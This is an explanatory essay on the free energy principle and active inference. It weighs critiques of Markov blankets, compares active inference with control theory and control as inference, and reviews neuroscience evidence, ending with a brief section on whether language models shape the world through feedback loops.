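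A person has less reason to look at the picture instead of picking up the cup if their model predicts more than what they will see. Suppose they predict the sight, touch and weight of the cup, and each of the three errors adds 2 to free energy, for a total of 6. Looking at the picture removes only the visual error and lowers the total to 4, whereas picking up the cup removes all three and lowers it to 0. The person can also move their fingers and see whether the hand in the picture moves.

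None of this helps against a good enough fake. A headset and glove that reproduced the sight, touch and weight, and responded to every movement, would also lower the total to 0. The person might notice later that imaginary tea doesn't quench their thirst, because the body sends signals of its own. But those signals are sensations too, and people can alter them. A painkiller removes the pain of a broken ankle without mending the bone. Taking one is often sensible, but someone who only wanted the pain to stop would have no reason to see a doctor as well.

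### Wanting a sight or wanting a cup

Keeping preferences separate from beliefs solves the problem of the wishful animal. The animal can keep its prior of 0.2 for water, conclude that the chance of water here is 0.06, and still give water a probability of 0.9 in its preferred outcomes. The preference then affects where the animal goes next but not what it thinks it has seen.

Preferences don't solve the problem of the picture, because they are usually about observations, as Junker and colleagues explain. Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to seeing its hand around a cup. It expects nine out of ten attempts to pick up the cup to succeed, but it can be certain of seeing the picture. The table shows the expected free energy, G, of each option under this preference and under a preference for the state of holding the cup. There is no ambiguity in either case.

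| Option | G if the goal is the sight | G if the goal is the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reach for the cup | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Look at the picture | 0.010 | 4.605 |

An agent that wants only to see an object will choose a picture of it, even with entirely accurate beliefs. It knows that its hand is empty, but holding the object isn't part of its goal.

Preferences about observations can also lead an agent to avoid bad news. Suppose someone has an unopened letter containing medical test results and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they are ill. Their preferences assign a probability of 0.6 to reading good news, 0.399 to reading nothing and 0.001 to reading bad news. Opening the letter has a G of 1.82, even after subtracting 0.61 for the information gained, and leaving it closed has a G of 0.92, so they leave it closed. If they cared about the illness instead of the news, they would have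 no reason to avoid the letter, since reading it can't make them ill, and a good reason to open it if the result could help them choose a treatment.

This resembles real behaviour more closely than the picture does. Hyland and Albarracin cite evidence that people spend more time on news that agrees with them, even when equally credible news that doesn't is available. Choosing what to read, like choosing where to look, changes the evidence the brain receives, even if the brain weighs that evidence correctly.

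Preferences about states are safer than preferences about observations, but they depend on the agent's model distinguishing those states. If the model has a single state for "hand around a cup" and infers it whenever the agent sees the right image, looking at a picture of a hand around a cup counts as holding the cup. The agent will then still choose the picture, because it is the more reliable option.

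## Where does sensing end and acting begin?

When someone predicts that they will be holding a cup, their eyes should signal any mismatch with that prediction to the brain, and their hand should remove the mismatch. Filan raised this as a puzzle with Kulveit. If the brain sends predictions to both the eyes and the hands, some difference between them must explain why the eyes sense and the hands act.

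Proponents of the free energy principle distinguish sensing from acting using the Markov blanket, the set of states that statistically separates a system's inside from its outside. It consists of sensory states, which the outside influences directly, and active states, which the inside influences directly.

### Four kinds of state

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) sets out which states may directly change which. The last two columns apply this scheme to a simple thermostat and a living cell.

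| Kind of state | Responds directly to | Thermostat | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | External, sensory, active | Room temperature | Chemicals around the cell |
| Sensory | External, sensory, active | Bend of a metal coil | Receptors on the surface |
| Active | Sensory, active, internal | Heater output | Release of signalling molecules |
| Internal | Sensory, active, internal | Control circuit | Chemistry inside the cell |

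The inside can't directly change the sensory states, and the outside can't directly change the active states. A cold room, for example, turns on the heater only through the coil and the circuit.

Write e for the external states, i for the internal states and b for the blanket, meaning the sensory and active states together. The blanket condition is

p(e, i | b) = p(e | b) p(i | b)

An engineer who knows how far the coil has bent and what the heater is doing should learn nothing more about the circuit by measuring the room temperature. Without that knowledge, they would learn a lot from the measurement, because the circuit usually turns the heater on when the room is cold.

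For every state of the blanket there is a most probable room temperature and a most probable state of the circuit. Pairing them gives a rule for reading a temperature off the circuit, so one can treat the circuit as if it had inferred a belief about the room. Aguilera and colleagues found that many simple systems allow such a pairing, but that it doesn't require a Markov blanket.

### A muscle that cannot contract

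In reply to Filan, Kulveit said that "the fundamental difference is located on the boundary", not deep in the brain. He imagined muscles that could no longer contract. These muscles would be sense organs, because if someone else moved the hand, they would still send signals about their length, and the brain would predict those signals just as it predicts signals from the eye.

Now suppose the muscle gains a little power. The brain predicts a contraction of 0.75, the muscle is at 0.6, and it can remove part of the error itself. If the belief then settles on whatever contraction results, the outcomes are:

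| Share of the error the muscle removes | Final contraction | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| One third | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Two thirds | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.75 | 0 |

The brain sends the same prediction in every row, but the muscle is a sense organ in the first row and an organ of action in the last, with no obvious point where it changes from one to the other. This fits the reflex account of movement, and it means that sensing and acting could share much of the brain's machinery.

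Filan asked whether any tissue in the body is halfway between sensing and acting. Kulveit suggested muscles, since people can feel the position of their joints with their eyes closed. In the scheme of four states, a muscle's length is neither purely active nor purely sensory, because it changes both when the brain sends the muscle a signal and when someone pulls on the arm. A modeller could count the firing of the muscle's spindles as sensory and the firing of its motor neurons as active. However, the brain also adjusts the spindles, so even their firing depends partly on internal states. The transition between sensing and acting is gradual in Kulveit's example, but the definition of a blanket requires a sharp division.

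The body's edge can't fully explain where sensing ends and acting begins. Muscle strength determines whether a person could remove a prediction error by acting, but not whether they will. Someone who lets a physiotherapist lift their arm can be as strong as someone who lifts it unaided. The first person revises their belief about where the arm is, while the second keeps predicting that the arm is raised until their muscles raise it. If active inference is right, the difference lies in how the brain weighs the prediction against the sensory evidence, which happens well inside the body's edge.

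### Looking as a kind of action

The eye is a good test of this distinction because it is a sense organ moved by muscles. Aguilera and colleagues mention retinal activity and the state of the eye muscles as a possible interface between the visual cortex and the position of an object. Retinal activity would count as sensory and the direction of gaze as active, so the boundary between sensing and acting would fall within the eye.

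Turning the eyes changes only the light that reaches the retina, not the object. The scheme allows for this because active states can change sensory states directly, without first changing anything outside.

The blanket accounts for eye movements, but it doesn't resolve Filan's worry about someone who looks at a picture of the cup instead of picking up the cup. Both count as action, because both start inside the blanket and move muscles. So although the blanket separates revising a belief from moving the body, it doesn't separate moving to change the world from moving to change the view.

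### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that proponents have changed what a Markov blanket is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for diagrams in which arrows run between variables. A variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A statistician estimating the variable can ignore everything else in the diagram if the values of the blanket are known.

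Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Pearl blanket, which is part of a scientist's model. They use "Friston blanket" for a boundary that exists in the world, such as a cell membrane. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that Friston blankets exist.

Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a tap from a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make the patient's spinal neurons fire. If the command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are active states because they are its effect. The hammer must also belong to the blanket because it is another cause of the same effect. If the neurons have fired, learning that the hammer fell makes it less likely that the patient meant to kick. This is statistically correct, but it makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary.

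Moving the boundary between sensing and acting doesn't solve the problem. If we count the spinal neurons as internal, the leg's movement becomes the active state, and anyone who kicks the leg plays the same role as the hammer.

A blanket also depends on what the modeller decides to include. In 2013, Friston simulated a soup of particles and found a cluster with something like a membrane around it. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he defined the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, and that he counted electrochemical influences but ignored other forces between the particles. The forces worked only at short range, so the blanket surrounded the inside, as one would expect.

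Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a range of positions between the two kinds of blanket. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022, revised 2025), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, deny that they have confused map and territory. They argue that the scientist's model describes a system that itself behaves like a model of its surroundings, and that describing the system this way does not confuse it with the scientist's model.

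That is a fair answer to the charge of confusion, but it assumes that someone has already found the right boundary, which is the difficulty with the hammer. Ramstead and colleagues also make the line between sensing and acting harder to interpret by stressing that the blanket is symmetric. If the inside and the outside swap places, and the sensory and active states swap too, the permitted influences stay the same. The heater is then the room's sense organ, and the room acts by bending the coil. They accept that the environment is also an agent that models the organism. We therefore can't use the blanket to tell sensing from acting until we have chosen which side to call the agent.

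### How many systems have a blanket?

As Aguilera and colleagues explain, a system can have the right pattern of direct influences without the statistical independence that defines a Markov blanket, and vice versa. Proponents often assumed that the pattern guaranteed a Markov blanket. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) challenged this assumption.

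This is because the blanket condition concerns the present, while influences take time. Suppose the heater warms both the room and the thermostat's circuit board, and both stay warm for a while after it goes off. Someone who knows that the heater is off now, but not how long it has been off, can still infer from a warm room that the board is probably warm too.

The effect grows with the strength of the influence. Suppose the heater's output, the room and the board all fluctuate at random to the same degree and return to their resting values at the same rate, and the heater pushes the room and the board with strength c. Given the heater's present output, the correlation between the room and the board is c²/(4 + c²). At a strength of 0.1 the correlation is 0.0025, so the blanket is nearly perfect. It rises to 0.2 at a strength of 1 and 0.5 at a strength of 2.

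Aguilera and colleagues examined the simplest class of suitable systems, in which every response is proportional to its cause and influences are weak. Few of them had an exact blanket. The link to free energy also required different kinds of state to influence each other equally strongly. In the thermostat, the coil would have to warm the room as strongly as the room bends the coil.

Equal influence causes a worse problem for action. The outside can't directly change the active states, so the active states can't directly change the outside either. The heater could heat the room only through the coil. This is a peculiar requirement for a theory of action, and Aguilera and colleagues say we can't generally expect living things to meet it.

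Aguilera and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even to systems that qualify. Some of Friston's derivations treat the change in a system's average state as if it were the average of its changes. The claim in more recent versions is only that the system appears to perform inference on average. They reply that the average can be misleading because it leaves out the system's history. In one of their examples, a system spirals in towards its resting point although the average flow suggests that it should move away.

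In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) respond by working out when the pattern of influences does produce a blanket, for systems whose long-run states follow a bell curve. They leave open whether realistic models meet these conditions, which they say future work should check. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that the earlier equations were ambiguous but argue that the critics misinterpret how surprise relates to free energy.

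*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) also points out two physical exceptions, X-rays and gravity, which act on neurons directly without passing through the senses. A defender could answer that gravity hardly varies, so it carries almost no information about the outside world, and that few brains are exposed to many X-rays. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the blanket an approximation, and someone would need to show that the approximation is close enough.

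### What "as if" means

Friston often writes that organisms behave "as if" they were making inferences. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, he explains that the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence that people can interpret in several ways. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. Friston says this involves no approximation when predicting the moon's path, although anyone planning a landing needs to know about the craters. He argues that inference can likewise be an exact description of the brain at the scale of large groups of neurons.

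Ramstead and colleagues likewise say that a system need not literally perform inference, just as a physical object need not calculate its path to follow it. This makes the principle much easier to accept for bacteria and thermostats. But it doesn't answer Aguilera and colleagues, because an equivalence holds only when its conditions are met. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* also says that if organisms flagrantly violate the conditions, the principle is no use even for interpreting them.

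In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, Gomez-Marin warns that scientists are tempted to read "as if" as "is", and asks whether and how the free energy principle could be wrong.

### Is the principle a tautology?

Byrnes thinks the free energy principle couldn't be wrong, because it is a tautology. It follows from premises such as an organism keeping its body intact and its internal conditions steady, so one can derive directly from those premises anything that one can derive from the principle. Ramstead and colleagues largely agree, and compare trying to falsify the principle to trying to falsify calculus.

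A tautology can still be useful. Byrnes's example is Noether's theorem, which shows that every symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a quantity that stays constant. Physicists could do without the theorem, but they would have to keep reproving it in special cases. Byrnes sees no such benefit from the free energy principle, because every claim about the brain's algorithms he has come across so far was easier to explain without it.

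Roman Leventov offers a counterexample in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Researchers connected neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong and reported apparent learning within five minutes. Leventov doubts that anyone could easily explain this without active inference. A commenter noted that the neurons hit the ball only about once per rally, with a paddle that seemed to fill almost half the screen. Leventov admitted to only skimming the study and said that a form of reinforcement learning would fit the neurons' behaviour equally well. The example therefore supports active inference only weakly and does not support the free energy principle behind it.

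His better argument is that a general framework gives researchers a common vocabulary for very different systems. That vocabulary may be worth having, but it isn't evidence that the systems work the same way.

### What does a thermostat predict?

Byrnes tests the vocabulary on the thermostat, which "predicts" a steady temperature only implicitly. He asks what happens if the coil sticks, if the heater can start only once an hour, or if two thermostats control one heater.

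Suppose the two thermostats are in the same room, one set to 19°C and the other to 21°C. The room stays at about 19°C if both have to call for heat before the heater starts, and at about 21°C if either is enough. An engineer can see this at once by thinking about switches. The word "predicts" adds nothing here, because you have to work out what the combined system does before you can say what it predicts.

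Leventov replies that control theory works well for machines that people design but is incomplete for brains, which grow and learn. This is a good reason to want more than control theory for brains, but it doesn't show that "prediction" is the right word for what a thermostat does.

A thermostat's implicit prediction differs from a weather computer's explicit one in how it responds to error. If the heater fails and the room cools to 15°C, the thermostat still "predicts" 20°C and keeps calling for heat, because its setting doesn't change with the room's temperature. A computer forecasting the room's temperature would correct itself and soon predict 15°C.

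Byrnes defines the explicit kind of prediction but gives only an example of the implicit kind, so Leventov's complaint that Byrnes never defines the two kinds is only half true.

More importantly, Leventov concedes that the principle, as he reads it, covers only beliefs about the present, because a system's internal states over some period reflect the outside over the same period. Goals are beliefs about the future, so active inference has to add them. He therefore prefers to call active inference "inspired by" the principle rather than derived from it. Theorists have had difficulty deriving expected free energy from F, which is consistent with his view.

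### Two routes under one description

If the free energy principle is only an "as if" description, it can show at most that one equation fits both perception and action, not that they share a mechanism. The claims that reflexes fulfil predictions and that the brain discounts its senses during movement need their own evidence, and they could still be true if the mathematics of Markov blankets is wrong. Aguilera and colleagues say that theories such as predictive coding don't entirely depend on the principle, although they get much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support" from it.

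Two heating systems can both keep a room at 20°C. One has a thermostat with a metal coil. The other has a computer that forecasts the temperature, compares the forecast with a target of 20°C and switches the heater accordingly. While both systems work, researchers could describe either as minimising surprise under a model that expects 20°C. If the heater fails, the computer can forecast 15°C while its target stays at 20°C, and it could use the difference to report a fault. The coil has no forecast to compare with its target. To find out which system a brain resembles, researchers have to examine how it works inside or disturb it and see what changes.

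## Can one algorithm do both jobs?

An agent could reduce free energy by one method when it perceives and by another when it acts, because there can be more than one way to minimise the same quantity. For example, someone looking for the lowest point in a valley can walk downhill, or can visit places at random and remember the lowest.

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes accepts that one equation can cover both perception and action, but argues that brains need at least partly separate algorithms for them. He thinks the two "can't be the same algorithm" because a failed prediction and a failed action leave the agent with different information.

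### What a mistake reveals

When a prediction fails, the senses show what the agent should have predicted, so it can learn from the correct answer. This is called supervised learning. But nothing shows the agent which other action would have worked when one fails, so it can only try actions and repeat those that turn out well, which is called reinforcement learning.

Suppose a panel has ten lamps, and the same lamp always comes on. Someone who predicts the wrong lamp still sees the right one, and so learns the answer in one look. That look gives 2.303 units of information, using natural logarithms. Now suppose the panel has ten buttons, only one of which works. A wrong first press rules out only that button and gives 0.105 units. Finding the right button takes 5.5 presses on average.

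The division between the two kinds of learning doesn't exactly match the division between perception and action. Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. Byrnes notes that the critic can use supervised learning. If it predicts a reward of 3 and the actual reward is 5, its prediction was 2 too low. Only the actor lacks a correct answer to learn from. Comparing the reward with the prediction can show that an action went better than expected, but not whether another action would have gone better still.

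### Working out an action from a model

The person at the panel would need only one press if they had a wiring diagram. More generally, an agent with a good model can calculate which action would have worked. Suppose a player's dart lands 10 cm left of the target. If she knows that turning her hand by 1 degree moves the dart by 4 cm, she can calculate that she should have aimed 2.5 degrees further right. She now knows the correct action, just as her senses give her the correct answer when a prediction fails.

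She needs to know how her sensations change with her actions, which is the factor do/da in the action equation. She can learn this through supervised learning by turning her hand, predicting where the dart will land and comparing the prediction with the result.

*Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) describes AICON, a robotics method that works along these lines. AICON connects a robot's beliefs through regularities in its world, such as the fact that a cube moves with the hand that holds it. In perception, the robot uses this regularity to update its belief about the cube when its hand moves. In action, it uses the slope of the same update to work out how to move its hand to bring the cube closer to the goal.

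The connection between hand and cube gets stronger as the robot becomes surer that it is holding the cube. If it is 90 per cent sure, it should expect a 10 cm hand movement to move the cube 9 cm on average, and if it is 10 per cent sure, only 1 cm. The robot follows whichever route to the goal has the steepest slope, so it grasps the cube before trying to move it. Mengers and colleagues report that a real robot has opened drawers this way without searching through possible futures.

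This is a good example of one calculation serving both perception and action. But the designers had to write down the regularities, and AICON can't exploit any they left out. Mengers and colleagues also say that planning can avoid dead ends that trap methods based only on the present. If the goal is behind a wall, for instance, the robot may have to move away from the goal first, but following the slope would take it into the wall.

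An agent also needs trial and error when its model is missing or poor. Supervised learning corrects its predictions only about the buttons it presses, so it has to decide which to try. Expected free energy favours informative actions, but the agent still has to press a button to learn what it does. Small errors in a model also build up. If each step of a forecast has a 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that all fifty steps are right is 0.61. For a long task, practice may therefore work better than calculating actions from the model.

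Byrnes is right about an agent that is learning to act in an unfamiliar world, but his argument is too strong for one that already knows what its actions do.

### Steering a boat

In control engineering, linear quadratic Gaussian control is an exact theory of both estimation and control for systems in which effects are proportional to causes, noise follows a bell curve and penalties grow with the square of the error. The best estimator is the Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a forecast based on the previous estimate. The best controller is the linear quadratic regulator, which corrects a certain share of the estimated error at each step.

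Suppose the crew of a motorboat want to stay over a fishing spot. Each minute, the waves move the boat along a line by a random amount with a variance of 1. The satellite reading of its position also has an error with a variance of 1. The penalty for each minute is the square of the boat's distance from the spot plus the square of the distance the motor moves it.

The crew know exactly where they are at the start. After a minute of waves, their forecast has a variance of 1, the same as the reading's, so they should give the reading a weight of 0.5. That reduces the variance to 0.5, and the next minute of waves raises it to 1.5, so they should give the next reading a weight of 0.6. If the variance is P before one reading, it is 1 + P/(1 + P) before the next.

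The same rule applies to the motor, but the crew have to work backwards from the end of the trip. Let S be the future cost of each square metre of error that remains after a move, leaving out the unavoidable cost of the waves. With one minute left, S is 1 because there is no point in using the motor again after this move. The best move then corrects half of the error. One minute earlier, S is 1.5 and the best move corrects 0.6 of the error. Each minute further back changes S to 1 + S/(1 + S).

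| Step | Variance before the reading, counting forward from the start | Weight of the reading | Future cost of an error, counting back from the end | Share of the error to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.615 | 1.6 | 0.615 |
| 4 | 1.615 | 0.618 | 1.615 | 0.618 |

Engineers call the two problems duals. One computer routine can solve both if the user replaces noise with cost and reverses the direction of time. This is real support for a shared algorithm, but the routine has to run twice, on different information. The uncertainty about the boat's position depends on readings that have already arrived, while the cost of an error depends on what is still to come. (On a long trip both numbers settle at 0.618, and the crew could simply remember them.)

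The crew can also solve the two problems separately, which engineers call the separation principle. If the variance of the satellite signal rose to 4, the weight of the reading would settle at 0.39, but the best move would still correct 0.618 of the estimated error. If instead the penalty for using the motor became four times as large, the share to correct would fall to 0.39 and the weight of the reading would stay at 0.618.

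### What active inference gives up

Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory*, compare the separation principle to the view that perception and action are separate modules of the mind. They list five conditions for it:

- effects are proportional to causes;
- the noise follows a bell curve;
- the variances of the noise are known;
- costs grow with the square of the error;
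- the estimator knows every input to the system, including the agent's own motor commands.

They accept that brains might meet the first four conditions approximately, but say that a copy of the motor command is "either present or not". Active inference does not use this copy, so they conclude that it gives up the separation.

The brain's copy of its commands is probably not all or nothing. If the boat's crew knew only roughly how far the motor had moved them, their estimates would be a little worse, but they could still treat estimating and steering as separate jobs. A brain's copy could be similarly rough.

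A more important difference is how goals affect beliefs. A crew that decides to fish 10 metres further on doesn't change its mind about where the boat is. In active inference models of movement, however, the goal is a prior, so it shifts the belief towards the goal. The cold animal whose receptors registered 35°C believed its temperature was 36°C because it expected 37°C. If it had expected 39°C, it would have believed 37°C. *On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2020) describes this as biasing the estimator to infer desired states instead of observed ones.

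*Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) compared the two designs in simulation. Each had to bring a 1 kg block on a frictionless surface to rest at a set point. The standard controller estimated the block's position and speed accurately and stopped it at the set point. The active inference agent falsely modelled the block as attached to a spring and a damper that drew it to the set point. Its estimates were very inaccurate, but it also stopped the block at the set point.

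Baltieri and Buckley then applied an outside force that neither model included. The standard controller estimated the block's position incorrectly and let it drift away, while the active inference agent kept it in place.

Baltieri and Buckley trace this advantage to integral control, an old engineering technique, rather than to combining perception and action. In the action equation, the error determines how fast the action changes, so the push keeps growing until the error is gone. If a controller instead pushed back with 0.5 newtons per metre of error, a steady force of 5 newtons would hold the block 10 metres from its target. Engineers can add integral control to an ordinary controller, or have the filter estimate the unknown force too. The simulation is therefore better evidence for integral control than for giving up the separation between perception and action.

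An agent can also give up part of the separation between perception and action without distorting its perception. *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control* (2019) derives an active inference controller for the linear case. The controller estimates the present with an ordinary Kalman filter, which its goals don't affect, but how strongly it responds depends on how uncertain the estimate is. A crew using this controller in fog would correct a different share of the error than in clear weather, even with the same best estimate.

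### Inferring an action from success

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own way of treating action as inference, called control as inference. They add to the agent's model an imaginary observation that the agent is acting optimally. The probability of this observation is e to the power of the reward, where rewards are zero or less. The agent then infers its actions from the observation. If two actions are equally probable beforehand and have rewards of 0 and −1, their inferred probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

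*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) finds that the two frameworks differ mainly in where goals enter. Control as inference puts goals in the imaginary observation and leaves the agent's model of the world unbiased, whereas active inference puts them in the model itself, as biased expectations about what the agent will sense. This difference gives active inference agents a drive to seek information, while control as inference explores only by making actions more random.

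The contrast is less sharp for active inference agents that store preferred outcomes separately, much like a reward function. But *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) says the theory does not require this. In one version, the agent's preferences are its model's predictions, averaged over its possible actions. An agent whose model made cold probable on average would prefer cold.

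Control as inference also needs a restriction that perception doesn't. Suppose a gamble has a reward of 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, while a safe option always has a reward of −3. The gamble is much worse on average, with a reward of −9. But ordinary inference treats success as already observed, and so favours the option under which success is more probable. This imaginary observation has a probability of 0.100 under the gamble and 0.050 under the safe option, so inference gives the gamble a probability of 0.67.

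Millidge and colleagues explain that such an agent seeks risk because it assumes it can change how the world behaves to avoid bad outcomes. The usual remedy is to stop the agent from revising its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions, which lowers the gamble's probability to 0.002. Perception revises beliefs to fit the evidence, but the planner must not revise these beliefs to fit the success it imagines, so the same inference procedure can't do both jobs without a change.

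### More general formulas

In 2020 Danijar Hafner, Friston and others proposed a still more general scheme, in which perception and action both minimise the divergence between a target distribution and the actual distribution of sensations and beliefs. The target combines the agent's model of the world with its goals. The agent can't change its past sensations, so for the past it can only change its beliefs, and the divergence reduces to variational free energy plus a constant. For the future, it can also change its sensations by acting.

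Perception and action share this objective, but they still don't share an algorithm. As with variational free energy, the agent can use the sensations it already has to work out how changing its belief would affect the objective, but to work out the effect of an action it has to know how the world responds.

Gottwald and Braun warn that researchers use two different notions of free energy for action. One is variational free energy, which expresses goals as probabilities. The other weighs expected utility against a penalty for departing from a default way of choosing, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the default gives equal probability to two actions with utilities of 0 and −1, and the utility and the penalty have equal weight, the best probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Control as inference gives the same probabilities, but here the agent need not imagine that it has observed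 anything. Because inference and a trade-off can give the same result, we can't tell from the formula alone which one a brain uses.

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) explains why beliefs and desires are so easy to exchange in formulas of this kind. An expected value is a sum of values, each multiplied by its probability, so different combinations of probabilities and values can lead to the same choices.

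Suppose a realist values success at 1 and gives it a probability of 1/2, while an optimist values it at 1/2 and gives it a probability of 2/3. Where the realist assigns a value v, the optimist assigns v/(1 + v), and the optimist's probabilities shift towards good outcomes to compensate. The attempt is worth 0.5 to the realist and 0.33 to the optimist. A certain gain that the realist values at 0.4 is worth 0.29 to the optimist. Both prefer the attempt, and they would agree about every other choice too.

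However, they would predict different results. Over 300 attempts, the realist expects 150 successes and the optimist expects 200. If about 150 succeed, the optimist will lower their probability of success, and their choices will change unless they also adjust the values. The exchange therefore works for choosing actions, but fails when the same probabilities must also be used for perception. Rosas and colleagues regard the claim that all perception and action reduce to inference as an empirical one, outside the scope of their mathematics.

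Rosas and colleagues also discuss the Bellman equation, which is the general form of the boat's backward calculation. Plans in standard active inference need not satisfy this equation beyond a single step, but *Sophisticated inference* restores the step-by-step calculation.

The schemes put goals in different places:

| Scheme | Where goals enter | Do goals bias beliefs about the present? |
|---|---|---|
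| Standard linear control | Cost function | No |
| Active inference models of movement | Prior for the current state | Yes |
| Planning with expected free energy | Preferred outcomes | Not if the agent stores them separately |
| Control as inference | Imaginary observation of acting optimally | Not with the usual restriction |
| Divergence minimisation | Target distribution | They can, since the target also contains the model |
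| Utility with a cost for departing from a default | Utility function | No |

### Neurons in a dish

A layer of cortical cells in a dish appeared to learn Pong, although it has no separate reward system. If it can learn both to predict and to act, one kind of tissue may be enough for both.

Brett Kagan and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2022, grew human or mouse cortical neurons on an array of electrodes. Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position, and the cells' activity in other parts of the array moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular burst of pulses after a hit, and four seconds of pulses at random places and times after a miss. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons minimise free energy, they should change their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

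In 20-minute sessions, rallies were longer on average after the first five minutes than during them. The improvement was small, and cultures that did not receive this feedback did not show the same learning.

A simpler explanation is that random pulses may disrupt whatever pattern of activity preceded them, while a short regular burst leaves it intact. Patterns that led to hits would then last longer than patterns that led to misses. The cells could learn this way by trial and error, without needing a model of the game. The two kinds of feedback also differed in length, so predictability wasn't the only difference. A stricter test would follow each miss with the same number of pulses, in either a fixed or a random pattern. If the cells learned equally well from both, unpredictability could not be the cause.

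Takuya Isomura and colleagues (2023) tested the theory more precisely, but only for perception. They stimulated cultured rat neurons through 32 electrodes, using signals that mixed two hidden sources. Half of the electrodes followed the first source three quarters of the time and the second source otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, many neurons came to respond mainly to one source or the other. The researchers used data from the first ten sessions to predict how the connections would change later. Drugs that raised or lowered the cells' excitability disrupted the learning, much as altered priors would.

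A quantitative prediction about later sessions is better evidence than an explanation after the fact. But the method relies on a mathematical equivalence between free energy and the loss function that a certain kind of neural network minimises. Someone could make the same predictions from the equations for the cells' activity and connections, without describing the process as inference. The cells also had no way to act on their input, so the experiment can't show whether one algorithm serves both perception and action.

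### Separate systems in the brain

Byrnes thinks that in humans the model of the world depends mainly on the cortex, and the reinforcement learning critic depends mainly on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. This is his interpretation, but others have proposed similar divisions. In 1999 Kenji Doya suggested that the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) in reinforcement learning, and the cortex in finding patterns without a teacher.

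The best-known evidence concerns dopamine. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead, and their firing dropped if the juice did not arrive. A critic's error should follow the same pattern. Dopamine neurons send many of their fibres to the striatum.

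Experiments on reaching separate the two kinds of learning more directly. Jun Izawa and Reza Shadmehr (2011) had people reach for targets while a computer altered how a cursor moved in relation to their hand. Some people saw the cursor, and others found out only whether they had succeeded. Both groups learned to compensate, but only the people who had seen the cursor also changed their estimates of where their hand was.

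Damage to the cerebellum also affects the two kinds of learning differently. Amanda Therrien and colleagues (2016) found that patients with cerebellar damage could learn new reaching movements from feedback about success, although such patients usually learn poorly from errors they see. If one algorithm in one system handled both kinds of feedback, the damage should have impaired both in much the same way.

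However, the division is only partial. Later experiments found that dopamine neurons in rats also respond when a reward has an unexpected flavour, even if the rats value both flavours equally. If the neurons signalled only errors in predicted value, that signal should be zero in this case. The same neurons may therefore help the brain learn what will happen as well as how good it will be, even if different circuits use the signal for prediction and for action.

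## Do language models also make the world fit their predictions?

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text (strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word). If the model gave that word a probability of 0.25, its loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.386, which is the word's surprise under the model. Training on text therefore reduces surprise in the free energy principle's sense by changing the model to fit the text, as perception does.

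Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that language models also have a counterpart to action. What a model writes ends up on web pages, in software and in the plans of people who ask it for advice. Some of it then becomes training text for later models, so the training text can also come to fit the models' predictions.

In 2023 this second route was slow. Developers trained a new model about once a year, and the effects of the old one mostly didn't feed into the training. Kulveit and colleagues saw this slow, weak feedback as the main difference between language models and living things. They expected developers to strengthen it by training on published outputs or users' conversations, or by training continuously. Models would then start to make the world more like their predictions, and would also represent themselves more accurately.

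### How models get feedback now

Part of that description is now out of date. In 2026, language models work as agents that run a program, read the error message and try again. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train them on outcomes, such as whether the program passes its tests. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post from July 2026, argues that the model's outputs and their consequences now form a closed loop.

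This loop can reward a model for making its predictions come true only if the feedback is used to train the model. During a task, an agent's input includes the results of its actions, but its weights, the numbers set by training, usually don't change. Filan suggested to Kulveit in 2024 that even an ordinary conversation closes the loop, because each word a model writes becomes part of its input. Kulveit agreed, but compared this to a short-term memory that isn't saved. The model isn't being trained, so it isn't rewarded for accurate predictions, even those it made come true.

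Reinforcement learning does reward actions that change the world, but usually for succeeding at a task. A coding agent gets its reward when its program passes the tests, even if the agent predicted the result badly. The agent's behaviour is therefore not evidence that minimising prediction error leads to action.

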